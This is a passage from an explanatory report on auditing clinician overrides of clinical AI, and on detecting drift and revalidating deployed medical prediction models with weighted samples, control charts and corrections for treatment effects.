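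The department therefore adds a random sample of 400 accepted outputs, in which the experts find about eight errors. It now has 68 errors in 600 reviewed cases, or 11.3%. This is more than double the true error rate, because a third of the reviewed cases are overrides, compared with a tenth of all outputs. To correct for this, the department has to weight each reviewed case by the number of outputs it represents.

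| | All outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Outputs represented by each reviewed case | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 400 | 8 | 22.5 | 180 |
| Overridden | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 68 | – | 480 (4.8%) |

The same result comes from the formula

overall error rate = (share accepted × error rate among accepted) + (share overridden × error rate among overridden),

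which here is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

Real audits can go wrong in this way. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where physicians had overridden 4.2 million alerts. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. They reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up about four fifths of all overrides and egg allergy warnings numbered only 145. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the figure to about 87%, but this estimate depends heavily on the 37 duplicate drug warnings in the sample. The pharmacists judged that 32 of those were appropriately overridden.

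The error rate in department A's accepted sample is also imprecise, because it is based on only eight errors. The 95% confidence interval for 8 in 400 runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so clinicians could have accepted anywhere from about 80 to 350 errors. If we take the 300 overridden errors as known, clinicians could be catching anywhere from 46% to 79% of the AI's errors. The department would need to review about 3,000 accepted outputs to narrow the interval to half a percentage point either side of 2%.

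After the audit, about 172 patients still have a wrong result that nobody has noticed, because reviewers have found only eight of the 180 errors. Those eight are most useful as clues to where the others are. If five of them came from portable X-ray machines, the department should review every accepted output from those machines.

### Disagreements in radiology

Radiology departments can run discordance reviews, in which they compare the AI's output with the radiologist's report and review the cases where they differ. The largest recent example comes from an NHS trial that tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did not. Radiologists had the AI's findings for every patient in the trial,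 and the researchers compared those findings with 93,326 X-ray reports.

The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Not all of these 4,994 X-rays showed mistakes in the reports, because a report could agree with the AI about a suspicious mass and disagree about the size of the heart. The other 81% of the reviews took a lot of specialist time and led to no action.

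The researchers also followed patients to see who had lung cancer, and 558 did. Both the AI and the report had called the X-ray abnormal for 450 of them, the AI alone for 53, and the report alone for 22. For the other 33, both had called the X-ray normal. These patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had called it abnormal. A review of disagreements could never have selected those 33 X-rays. Some of the tumours may not have been visible, but a hospital can only find out whether they were by tracing patients with cancer back to their earlier X-rays.

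When an AI and a radiologist's report disagree, either can be wrong. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) compared software for finding lung nodules with radiologists' reports on 650 scans. The software and the reports disagreed on 546, including 340 where the difference could have affected the patient's care. An experienced radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the report in all but two.

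That reviewer could see both the AI's output and the original report, and may have hesitated to contradict a colleague's written opinion. Such hesitation probably doesn't explain a split of 544 to two, so the software probably did perform badly. But a reviewer who read the scans first might have found more than two errors in the reports.

Other reviews have favoured the AI. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, software looked for blood clots in the lungs on 1,534 heart scans. Its results differed from the radiologists' reports, as read by a language program, on 17 scans. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 of them. Radiologists had overlooked ten of these clots, and the other two were in the reports but the language program had missed them. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted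 Rib Fracture Detection*, researchers picked 11 cases where AI had flagged a rib fracture that was not in the report, and CT scans confirmed seven. Because the researchers chose the cases, these results can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that a "false positive" may be a fracture that the radiologist missed.

More independent readers make it less likely that everyone misses the same thing. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three programs that detect bleeding in the skull against two radiologists on 3,902 examinations. Experts adjudicated the 385 on which at least one of the five readers had reported a bleed, and confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of those. The experts did not adjudicate the other 3,517 because all five readers had called them negative. Estimating how often all five missed a bleed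 would require adjudicating a sample of those examinations.

The American College of Radiology (2026) has built a registry called Assess-AI that compares AI results with radiology reports across many hospitals and lets each hospital investigate its own disagreements. According to its *Assess-AI FAQs*, a large language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry uses them as a "surrogate ground truth". The registry can therefore compare thousands of cases with little human labour. But if the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist accepts its result, the registry will presumably record agreement, so greater over-reliance would make the software appear to perform better.

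### How to plan an audit

A hospital should start by dividing its cases into groups and deciding how many to review from each.

| Group | How to choose cases | What reviewers can find |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden outputs | At random | Errors that clinicians caught, and good advice they rejected |
| Accepted outputs | At random | Errors that reached patients |
| Patients for whom the AI was silent | At random from the patient list | Disease that the AI did not flag |
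| High-risk cases from any of these groups | All of them, or a large share | Rare and serious errors |

Silent cases are easy to forget because they may leave nothing in the AI's log. On the general ward described at the start, 886 patients had no sepsis alert, and four of them had sepsis. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the four only about 38% of the time. If 30 of the 886 later needed intensive care, including three of the four with sepsis, reviewing all 30 would find those three. The hospital should still sample the other 856 at random, in case the AI also misses patients nobody considered high-risk. Each patient should be in only one group so that the weights are correct.

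Software can also help choose high-risk cases. *RadCoT* describes a method that uses a language model to look for errors in radiology reports, though the method missed about a quarter of the complex errors of interpretation. Suppose a similar checker flags three quarters of the 180 errors that department A accepted, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. Reviewers would find 135 errors among the 576 flagged cases, compared with about 12 in a random sample of the same size. They would still need the random sample, because it is the only way to learn what the checker misses.

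Reviewers should make their own judgement before they see what the AI or the clinician decided. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how 30 radiologists at a British company checked an AI tool that detects bleeding in the skull. They read each scan before looking at the original report and the AI's image, and nobody audited their own reports. However, the auditors picked their cases from a shared list, and letting a computer choose would be safer. Mixing accepted and overridden cases also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that every case involves a disagreement.

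Reviewers should use everything now known, including later scans and the patient's outcome, to decide whether the AI was right, but only what the clinician could have known at the time to decide whether she acted reasonably. A clinician may have a good reason to reject a correct prediction, for instance because the patient does not want the treatment. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell", as they did for six of the Korean cases.

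A second reviewer should check every suspected error. Suppose one reviewer spots all eight errors among department A's 400 accepted outputs but also mislabels 2% of the correct outputs as errors. She will flag about 16 outputs, and about half of them will be correct. The second reviewer should also check some of the cases that the first one passed, without knowing which cases were flagged, and a third person can settle disagreements.

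Kappa can make such reviewers look less reliable than they are. In the Korean audit, it was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant. When nearly all alerts are irrelevant, two reviewers will agree on most of them by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. If each of two reviewers had judged 7.3% of the alerts relevant, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they agreed on about 93% of all alerts. An audit of rare AI errors should therefore also report the raw agreement and how often reviewers agreed that something was an error.

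Clinicians often give uninformative answers when asked why they overrode an output. In the Saudi hospitals, physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter. A short list of specific reasons would probably work better: the finding is absent, the patient's data are wrong, the problem is already known, or the advice doesn't suit this patient. To spare clinicians a form for every override, the hospital could ask only about those in its sample, soon after they happen.

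Finally, someone has to act on the results. Before the audit begins, the hospital should arrange how to tell patients quickly if reviewers find a missed cancer. Clinicians should learn which kinds of output were wrong, and the vendor needs the cases too. In *ECR*, a report from the European Congress of Radiology, Carey (2026) describes a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI finding from within their imaging software. "But there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected," said Sergey Morozov, one of the speakers. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, and said busy radiologists are unlikely to search for a vendor's email address to report a single case.

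### Why override rates make bad targets

Some radiologists at the congress worried that their disagreements with AI could be used against them. Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be with her. Her disagreements are a reasonable basis for starting an inquiry but not for concluding that she is at fault, since she may be the only one who reads the scans carefully enough to notice the AI's errors.

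In the audit by Cho and colleagues, a high override rate was a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. The most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the comparison group 78.9%, but reviewers judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). The rate still mattered, because the frequent overriders made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 54 in the other group. But a manager who saw only the rates would not have known that most overrides in both groups were inappropriate.

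A target could also make care worse. Suppose department A's managers tell clinicians to halve their overrides, and they comply by accepting 500 outputs that they would otherwise have rejected, chosen more or less at random. They will follow good advice 350 more times and bad advice 150 more times, so the errors that reach patients will rise from 180 to 330. A target for more overrides, perhaps set to prove that humans are supervising the AI, would encourage clinicians to reject good advice.

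Clinicians can also meet a target for low override rates without changing anything for patients. The Korean physicians who deleted an order and then entered it again were probably just trying to get their work done, but others could do the same deliberately to meet a target. Managers could instead track the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject and the share of right outputs that they follow, both estimated from a weighted sample. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, as it was at the Mayo Clinic, because reviewers can use it to choose which cases to look at next.

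## How is a model monitored and revalidated after deployment?

An audit shows how an AI and its users performed on cases from one period, so its results can go out of date. Drift is a change in patients, data or practice that can alter a model's performance after deployment. Hospitals monitor a model by measuring its performance repeatedly to notice drift early. They revalidate it by retesting it on recent local data against criteria set in advance.

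### What can change

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes of a fall in performance into changes in the model's inputs, changes in how common the outcome is, and changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome. It cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission, partly from their breathing rate and how they had arrived. COVID-19 changed both inputs, and the model got worse. The kidney-injury models described earlier are an example of the second cause, since they raised more false alarms as the condition became rarer.

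A change in the relationship between patient data and outcomes is harder to spot because the patients may look the same as before. Suppose a hospital adopts a new guideline for treating low blood pressure. Doctors who used to give a drug mainly to patients in danger may now give it earlier, and a model trained on the old pattern will overestimate the risk of the patients who receive it.

Sometimes only the data change. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* gives the example of a hospital that switches laboratory providers. If the new laboratory reports a result in different units, the model will misread every patient's result. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter, describes such faults as the easiest drift to fix but easy to miss, because the model itself has not changed. Staff need to find the cause before retraining the model,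 since it would learn the fault from a mixture of units.

### What to track

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no recent blood result | A change in what the same result means for a patient |
| Outputs | Share of patients with an alert | Whether the alerts are right |
| Discrimination | Area under the curve | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
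| Model calibration | Observed events divided by predicted events | Errors in two groups that cancel out |
| Subgroup results | Discrimination and calibration by age, ward or scanner | Problems in groups with very few events |

A hospital can check inputs and outputs on the same day, but must know patients' outcomes to check the other three. No single measure is enough. The area under the curve, for example, is the chance that a patient who has the event gets a higher score than a patient who does not. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, patients would stay in the same order and the area would not change. It can also fall when the model is no worse, for instance if a hospital sends its healthier patients home and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart.

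Some researchers suggest tracking which inputs contribute most to the model's predictions. Feng and colleagues warn that this shows only how much weight the model gives each input, and the model may still give weight to an input that no longer predicts the outcome.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests checking the number of alerts weekly, discrimination in each subgroup monthly and calibration quarterly. That may suit a large hospital, but a small one that expects ten events a month can't learn much from monthly results, because chance alone will often move the count by three or more.

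### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which sells electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that scores each patient from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the area under the curve as 0.63, whereas Epic had reported about 0.76 to 0.83.

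According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. By these figures, about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Some of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accept that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but consider its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise. The study doesn't show drift, because the model may have performed this badly at Michigan from the first day. A hospital can recognise a decline only if it measured performance at the start.

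The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, while the number of daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The fall in patients alone would have raised the share to about 14%.

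Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so they could show that nurses had more work but not that the model had become less accurate. Many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were very ill.

The evidence of a decline is better at the University of Pennsylvania, where an algorithm prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who are likely to die. Scientific American reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. According to the study's lead author, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

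Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while hospitals train the second on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

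Even the new version needs local testing, because the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases can differ between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60%. With each site using its own threshold, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

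### Six warning scores at Yale

Early warning scores estimate which patients on ordinary wards are about to deteriorate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. Three of the scores use AI, and the other three add up points for vital signs and can be calculated by hand. The researchers tested how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

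| Score | Type | Area under the curve, all campuses | Lowest and highest campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 |

The best AI score, eCART, would have given staff far fewer alerts than NEWS. At matched thresholds for moderate risk, eCART flagged 73,761 admissions and NEWS flagged 115,301, yet eCART missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. But NEWS, which is free to use, did better than Epic's AI score. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS typically gave eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for Epic's score.

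Edelson co-founded the company that makes eCART, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards from records, while the other two AI scores had run live, where clinicians could see and act on them. Edelson and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts.

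The study combined more than four years of data, so it can't show whether any score drifted, but it suggests that running a simple score alongside the AI would be useful for monitoring. All six scores did worse at campus F, which had the oldest patients, than at campus B. The area under the curve was 0.129 lower at campus F for Epic's score and 0.086 lower for the simpler NEWS. Much of the difference for Epic's score was therefore probably due to patients whose deterioration was harder to predict, and only the remainder would suggest a weakness in the software. The same comparison could help a hospital interpret a decline in the AI's performance from one year to the next.

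### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose a model predicts 100 events among 2,000 patients in one month, and 130 occur. The ratio of observed to expected events is 1.3. If the predictions are right, the count will still vary by chance. By the Poisson approximation, which works well for fairly uncommon events, its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number:

(130 − 100) ÷ √100 = 3 standard deviations.

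If monthly counts follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a count this high will occur by chance only about once in 740 months (62 years), so the hospital should investigate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.09 to 1.54, so the size of the problem is very uncertain.

The next step is to find which patients had the extra events. Suppose 200 of the patients are on dialysis and had 48 events when the model predicted 20, while the other 1,800 had 82 events when it predicted 80. The model still works well for nine patients in ten. Multiplying everyone's risk by 1.3 would correct the total, but the model would then predict 104 events among the 1,800, who had 82, and only 26 among the dialysis patients, who had 48.

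Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 of them each month and investigates every result more than two standard deviations from the prediction, it should expect about one false alarm a month. A deviation that recurs the next month deserves more attention.

### Finding small changes that last

Now suppose the number of events rises from 100 a month to about 110 and stays there. A hospital that waits for a month with 130 events may wait for years. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) finds such a change sooner by adding up small excesses:

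new total = previous total + observed events − expected events − allowance,

with the total reset to zero whenever it would be negative. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the change that the hospital wants to detect, here five events. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit, here 30.

| Month | Observed events | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
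| 1 | 108 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 112 | +7 | 10 |
| 3 | 104 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 115 | +10 | 19 |
| 5 | 109 | +4 | 23 |
| 6 | 113 | +8 | 31 |

The alarm comes in month six, although no single month stood out. A lower limit would have triggered it sooner but would also cause more false alarms. The averages below come from a standard approximation that treats the months as independent.

| Rule for investigating | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in finding a rise to 110 |
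|---|---|---|
| One month with 130 events | 62 years | 44 months |
| CUSUM total above 20 | 3 years | 4 months |
| CUSUM total above 30 | 10 years | 6 months |
| CUSUM total above 50 | 78 years | 10 months |

A CUSUM with a limit of 50 causes slightly fewer false alarms than the single-month rule and detects the small rise more than four times as fast. The two detect a sudden jump to 130 events a month about equally quickly.

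If the limit is set so that each chart gives one false alarm in ten years, a hospital with 20 models and six charts for each would get about one false alarm a month. The hospital may want a low limit for a model whose failures could kill people and a higher one for a model that predicts missed appointments.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated warning system for low blood pressure. They changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome after 30 patients, and the chart raised an alarm five patients later. The change was large and the simulated data were clean, so a hospital should not expect detection this fast. They acknowledge that very few studies have evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or a single private dataset.

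### Late and missing outcomes

If a model predicts death within a year, a hospital has to wait a year to find out whether this month's predictions were right. Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier outcome. For example, a hospital could check how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. Poor results at day five would be a reason to investigate, though good results wouldn't rule out a problem that affects only later deaths.

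Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. In the example with 130 events, if 30 of the patients had gone to another hospital when they fell ill, the first hospital would have counted only the 100 events it expected. A hospital should therefore track how many patients have missing outcomes and trace a random sample of them.

Other methods reduce the need for outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues for statistical tests that need few cases with known answers. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flags in real time when confidence in a radiology AI's output is low. A rise in these flags could reveal a new problem within days. But an AI's output can look trustworthy and still be wrong, so a hospital can't rely on the flags alone to confirm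 that a model is accurate.

### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes that a hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the other 900 would have an event. Doctors treat all the flagged patients, and treatment halves their risk.

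| | No one treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Observed events ÷ predicted events | 1.0 | 0.66 |

The model has prevented 20 events, but it now seems to overestimate risk and miss nearly half the events. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* uses the term "prediction paradox" for predictions that change behaviour and so become wrong. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) report simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, a model's sensitivity looked about 40% lower than it was, and its positive predictive value about 65% lower.

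Retraining on these data can be dangerous. The retrained model would learn that patients like the 100 have a 20% risk. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, doctors would no longer get alerts for these patients. If the doctors then stopped treating them, 40 in every 100 would have events instead of 20. The next retraining would restore the alerts, but only after patients had been harmed.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models, patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. Outcomes that depend on a clinician's opinion carry a similar risk.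 Feng and colleagues describe a team that updated a delirium model using assessments by people who could not see its predictions.

A harmful model can seem to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. The hospital starts using a model to reserve treatment for the patients most likely to survive six months, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

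As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive. If the patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more patients die, but the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

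Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, since it can't have changed anyone's outcome. Their proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The problem applies less to AI that detects something already present, such as a fracture on an X-ray, because treating the fracture doesn't make the detection wrong.

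### Can a hospital correct for treatment?

The most reliable solution is to hide the model's output for some patients, chosen at random, but this may harm those who would have triggered an alert. Suppose the hospital in the example sees 1,000 patients a month and hides the output for 5% of them. It would need about 18 months to estimate the flagged patients' untreated risk to within ten percentage points. If doctors treated none of the flagged patients whose alerts were hidden, about 18 preventable events would occur in that time. This risk is hard to justify once staff depend on the model.

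Ansari and colleagues explain that the seemingly simpler option of adding treatment as another input can make the model's predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise the predicted risk of people whom treatment has made safer.

They propose estimating what would have happened without the model. A hospital first estimates how much the treatment reduces risk, then uses the change in treatment rates to work out how many events the model prevented. In the simplest case, where doctors treat all flagged patients because of the alert,

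untreated risk = observed risk ÷ (1 − proportion of events that treatment prevents).

In the example, 20% ÷ (1 − 0.5) gives the correct 40%. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment prevented only a third of events, it would get 30%, and if it believed 60%, it would get 50%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and the hospital can't test whether it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The full method worked well in simulations, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

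The share of unflagged patients who stay well can be a useful check. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment does not distort this share if the model affects care only through its alerts. It is 98% in both columns of the table. But research on complacency suggests that clinicians may also check patients less when there is no alert, which would distort this measure too.

A different remedy is to build models that predict a patient's risk under a specified treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that this prevents later treatment decisions from corrupting the model. Developers would ideally train such a model on data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they again have to assume they have accounted for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

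Hospitals ultimately care whether patients do better, so they can also track outcomes after deploying a model. But other changes in care can affect outcomes, and an accurate model can fail to improve them because staff ignore it. A hospital that sees a ratio of 0.66 should therefore look at treatment rates and outcomes together before concluding that a model has drifted.

### When to revalidate

It makes sense for a hospital to revalidate a model both on fixed dates and when something triggers it. If the hospital relies only on a yearly test, a fault that begins at a random time will last six months on average before anyone looks for it. Triggers alone may miss a slow decline that never sets off an alarm. Triggers could include a control-chart alarm, a software update, a new scanner or laboratory, a new group of patients or a change in treatment guidelines. Feng and colleagues suggest that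 the monitoring team subscribe to hospital mailing lists so that it hears about such changes beforehand.

Staff at Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models, according to Scientific American. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Paragon Health Institute, 2025), Coleman and Pencina propose testing devices less often as they prove stable. This would save work, but a stable record is evidence only about the conditions in which the device has run. If a hospital replaces its scanners, even a device that has passed every test for five years should return to shorter intervals between tests.

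The sample has to contain enough patients with the disease to measure the model's sensitivity. If sensitivity is about 80%, a hospital needs about 246 such patients to estimate it to within five percentage points. At the disease rates in the earlier sepsis example, the hospital would have to sample about 1,230 intensive-care patients or 12,300 general-ward patients. If one patient in ten belongs to an ethnic group, that group would contribute only about 25 cases. If the model caught 20 of those, its true sensitivity in the group could be anywhere from 59% to 93%. Small hospitals may have to pool their results or test over a longer period.

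Before the test, the hospital should write down what counts as a pass. Suppose it requires the ratio of observed to expected events to be between 0.8 and 1.25. The model passes if the whole confidence interval lies inside those limits and fails if the whole interval lies outside them. The interval in the earlier example, 1.09 to 1.54, crosses the upper limit. The risks have almost certainly changed, but the hospital needs more data to tell whether the change is too large. Meanwhile, it could ask clinicians to check the affected patients more carefully.

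### Keep it, change it or switch it off

| Result of the test | Likely response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is within the limits | Keep the model | A small group may still do badly |
| Patients are in the right order but risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate it | The correction may suit some groups and not others |
| The model has become worse at ranking patients | Retrain it and test it as a new model | It may learn from chance patterns or treatment effects |
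| It fails in one identifiable group | Restrict its use | Staff may forget the restriction |
| It causes serious harm, or no one can fix it soon | Withdraw it | Patients lose whatever help it gave |

Recalibrating a model means adjusting its predicted risks to make them more accurate, for example by changing every 10% to 13%. This usually leaves patients ranked in the same order of risk, so it can't fix poor discrimination. Recalibration needs much less data than retraining, and hospitals accumulate data slowly, so Feng and colleagues consider simple updates often highly effective. For the model that failed on dialysis patients, the hospital could correct the risks for those patients alone or stop using the model for them.

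A retrained model can adapt to more complicated changes, but it may do worse than the old one. If developers use only recent data, the model can lose what it learned from older cases, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. If they use all the data, it may adapt too slowly. Some researchers want models to update continually, which would shorten the time that a bad model is used on patients. But Feng and colleagues note that many methods for continual updating offer no meaningful guarantee of performance over realistic periods. A hospital that used one would also be relying on a model that changes slightly each week and is no longer the one it tested.

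*Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends deciding, before a tool goes live, when it should be taken offline. This is good advice because people who have invested in a system will find reasons to keep it running. A hospital can also switch alerts off temporarily while it investigates, as Michigan did in 2020.

### Updates that surprise the user

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that updating an AI to be more accurate could reduce the joint performance of people and AI. People learn where an AI tends to fail, and an update can make this knowledge wrong.

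Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them from portable machines. The old version is wrong on 100 of the portable films and none of the others. A radiologist who has noticed this reads the portable films herself, makes 20 mistakes, and accepts the program's answer on the rest. The new version is wrong on only 20 portable films, but also on 40 of the others.

| | Old version | New version |
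|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 100 | 60 |
| Radiologist's errors on portable films | 20 | 20 |
| Program's errors that she accepts on other films | 0 | 40 |
| Total errors reaching patients | 20 | 60 |

The program's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but three times as many errors now reach patients. The radiologist is relying on the program as experience taught her to, and has done nothing careless.

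Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 860 of 900, or 96%, but the other 40 cases caused all the extra harm. They also propose training new versions with an added penalty for new errors, which preserves more of what users have learned but may reduce the gain in accuracy.

The same score can also mean something different when a new model replaces an old one. Michigan had been raising alerts at a score of 6 with Epic's first sepsis model, but the second model would need a threshold of 14 there to catch 60% of cases. Nurses who had learned to worry about a 6 would need to know about the change before the switch.

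Hospitals can find new errors in an updated model by running the old and new versions on the same patients. In the Epic comparison, the old version kept running silently after the new one took over. Running the new version silently first would be safer, because staff could examine the cases where the two disagree before anyone acted on the new version's outputs.

Language models need this kind of test especially often, because a vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing anything the clinician sees. A hospital could keep 500 past cases with agreed answers and run them through each new version. Suppose the old version gets 25 wrong and the new one 20. The new version may have corrected 15 errors and introduced 10 others. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the hospital can't conclude that the new version is better. It can still review the 10 new errors and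 warn clinicians if several involve, for example, drug doses in children. The hospital should add fresh cases regularly, since the saved ones may no longer resemble current patients or may have ended up in a newer model's training data.

The same language model can also give different answers to the same question. Scientific American reports that a team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, saw this happen within a short period while testing a tool for finding research on DNA variants. If a model answers a case correctly nine times in ten, a single test will usually miss the problem. Five runs would include at least one wrong answer about 41% of the time, and 20 runs about 88%. The hospital should therefore repeat the high-risk cases many times, and record the model's version and settings with every answer so that staff can later tell whether a different answer came from an update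 or from ordinary variation.

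## Who is responsible for monitoring, and how much of it is done?

In the earlier example, a hospital's model misreads a blood result because a new laboratory reports it in different units. The developer could fix this quickly but doesn't know that the laboratory has changed. The laboratory manager knows about the change but may not know that the model uses the result. A nurse notices some odd scores but can't tell whether the problem affects one patient or all of them. Together they know enough to find the fault, but they may never share what they know unless a law, a contract or the hospital's own policy requires it.

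| | What they know | What they can do | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model works, when it changes, and faults that other customers report | Test each version, announce updates, warn every customer about a fault | Patients' outcomes and clinicians' responses |
| Hospital | Outcomes, overrides, and local changes in patients, equipment and practice | Audit the model, restrict it or switch it off | Changes inside the product and faults at other hospitals |
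| Clinician | The patient in front of her | Check an output, act on it or override it, and report anything strange | Error rates, and what happened to most of her patients later |

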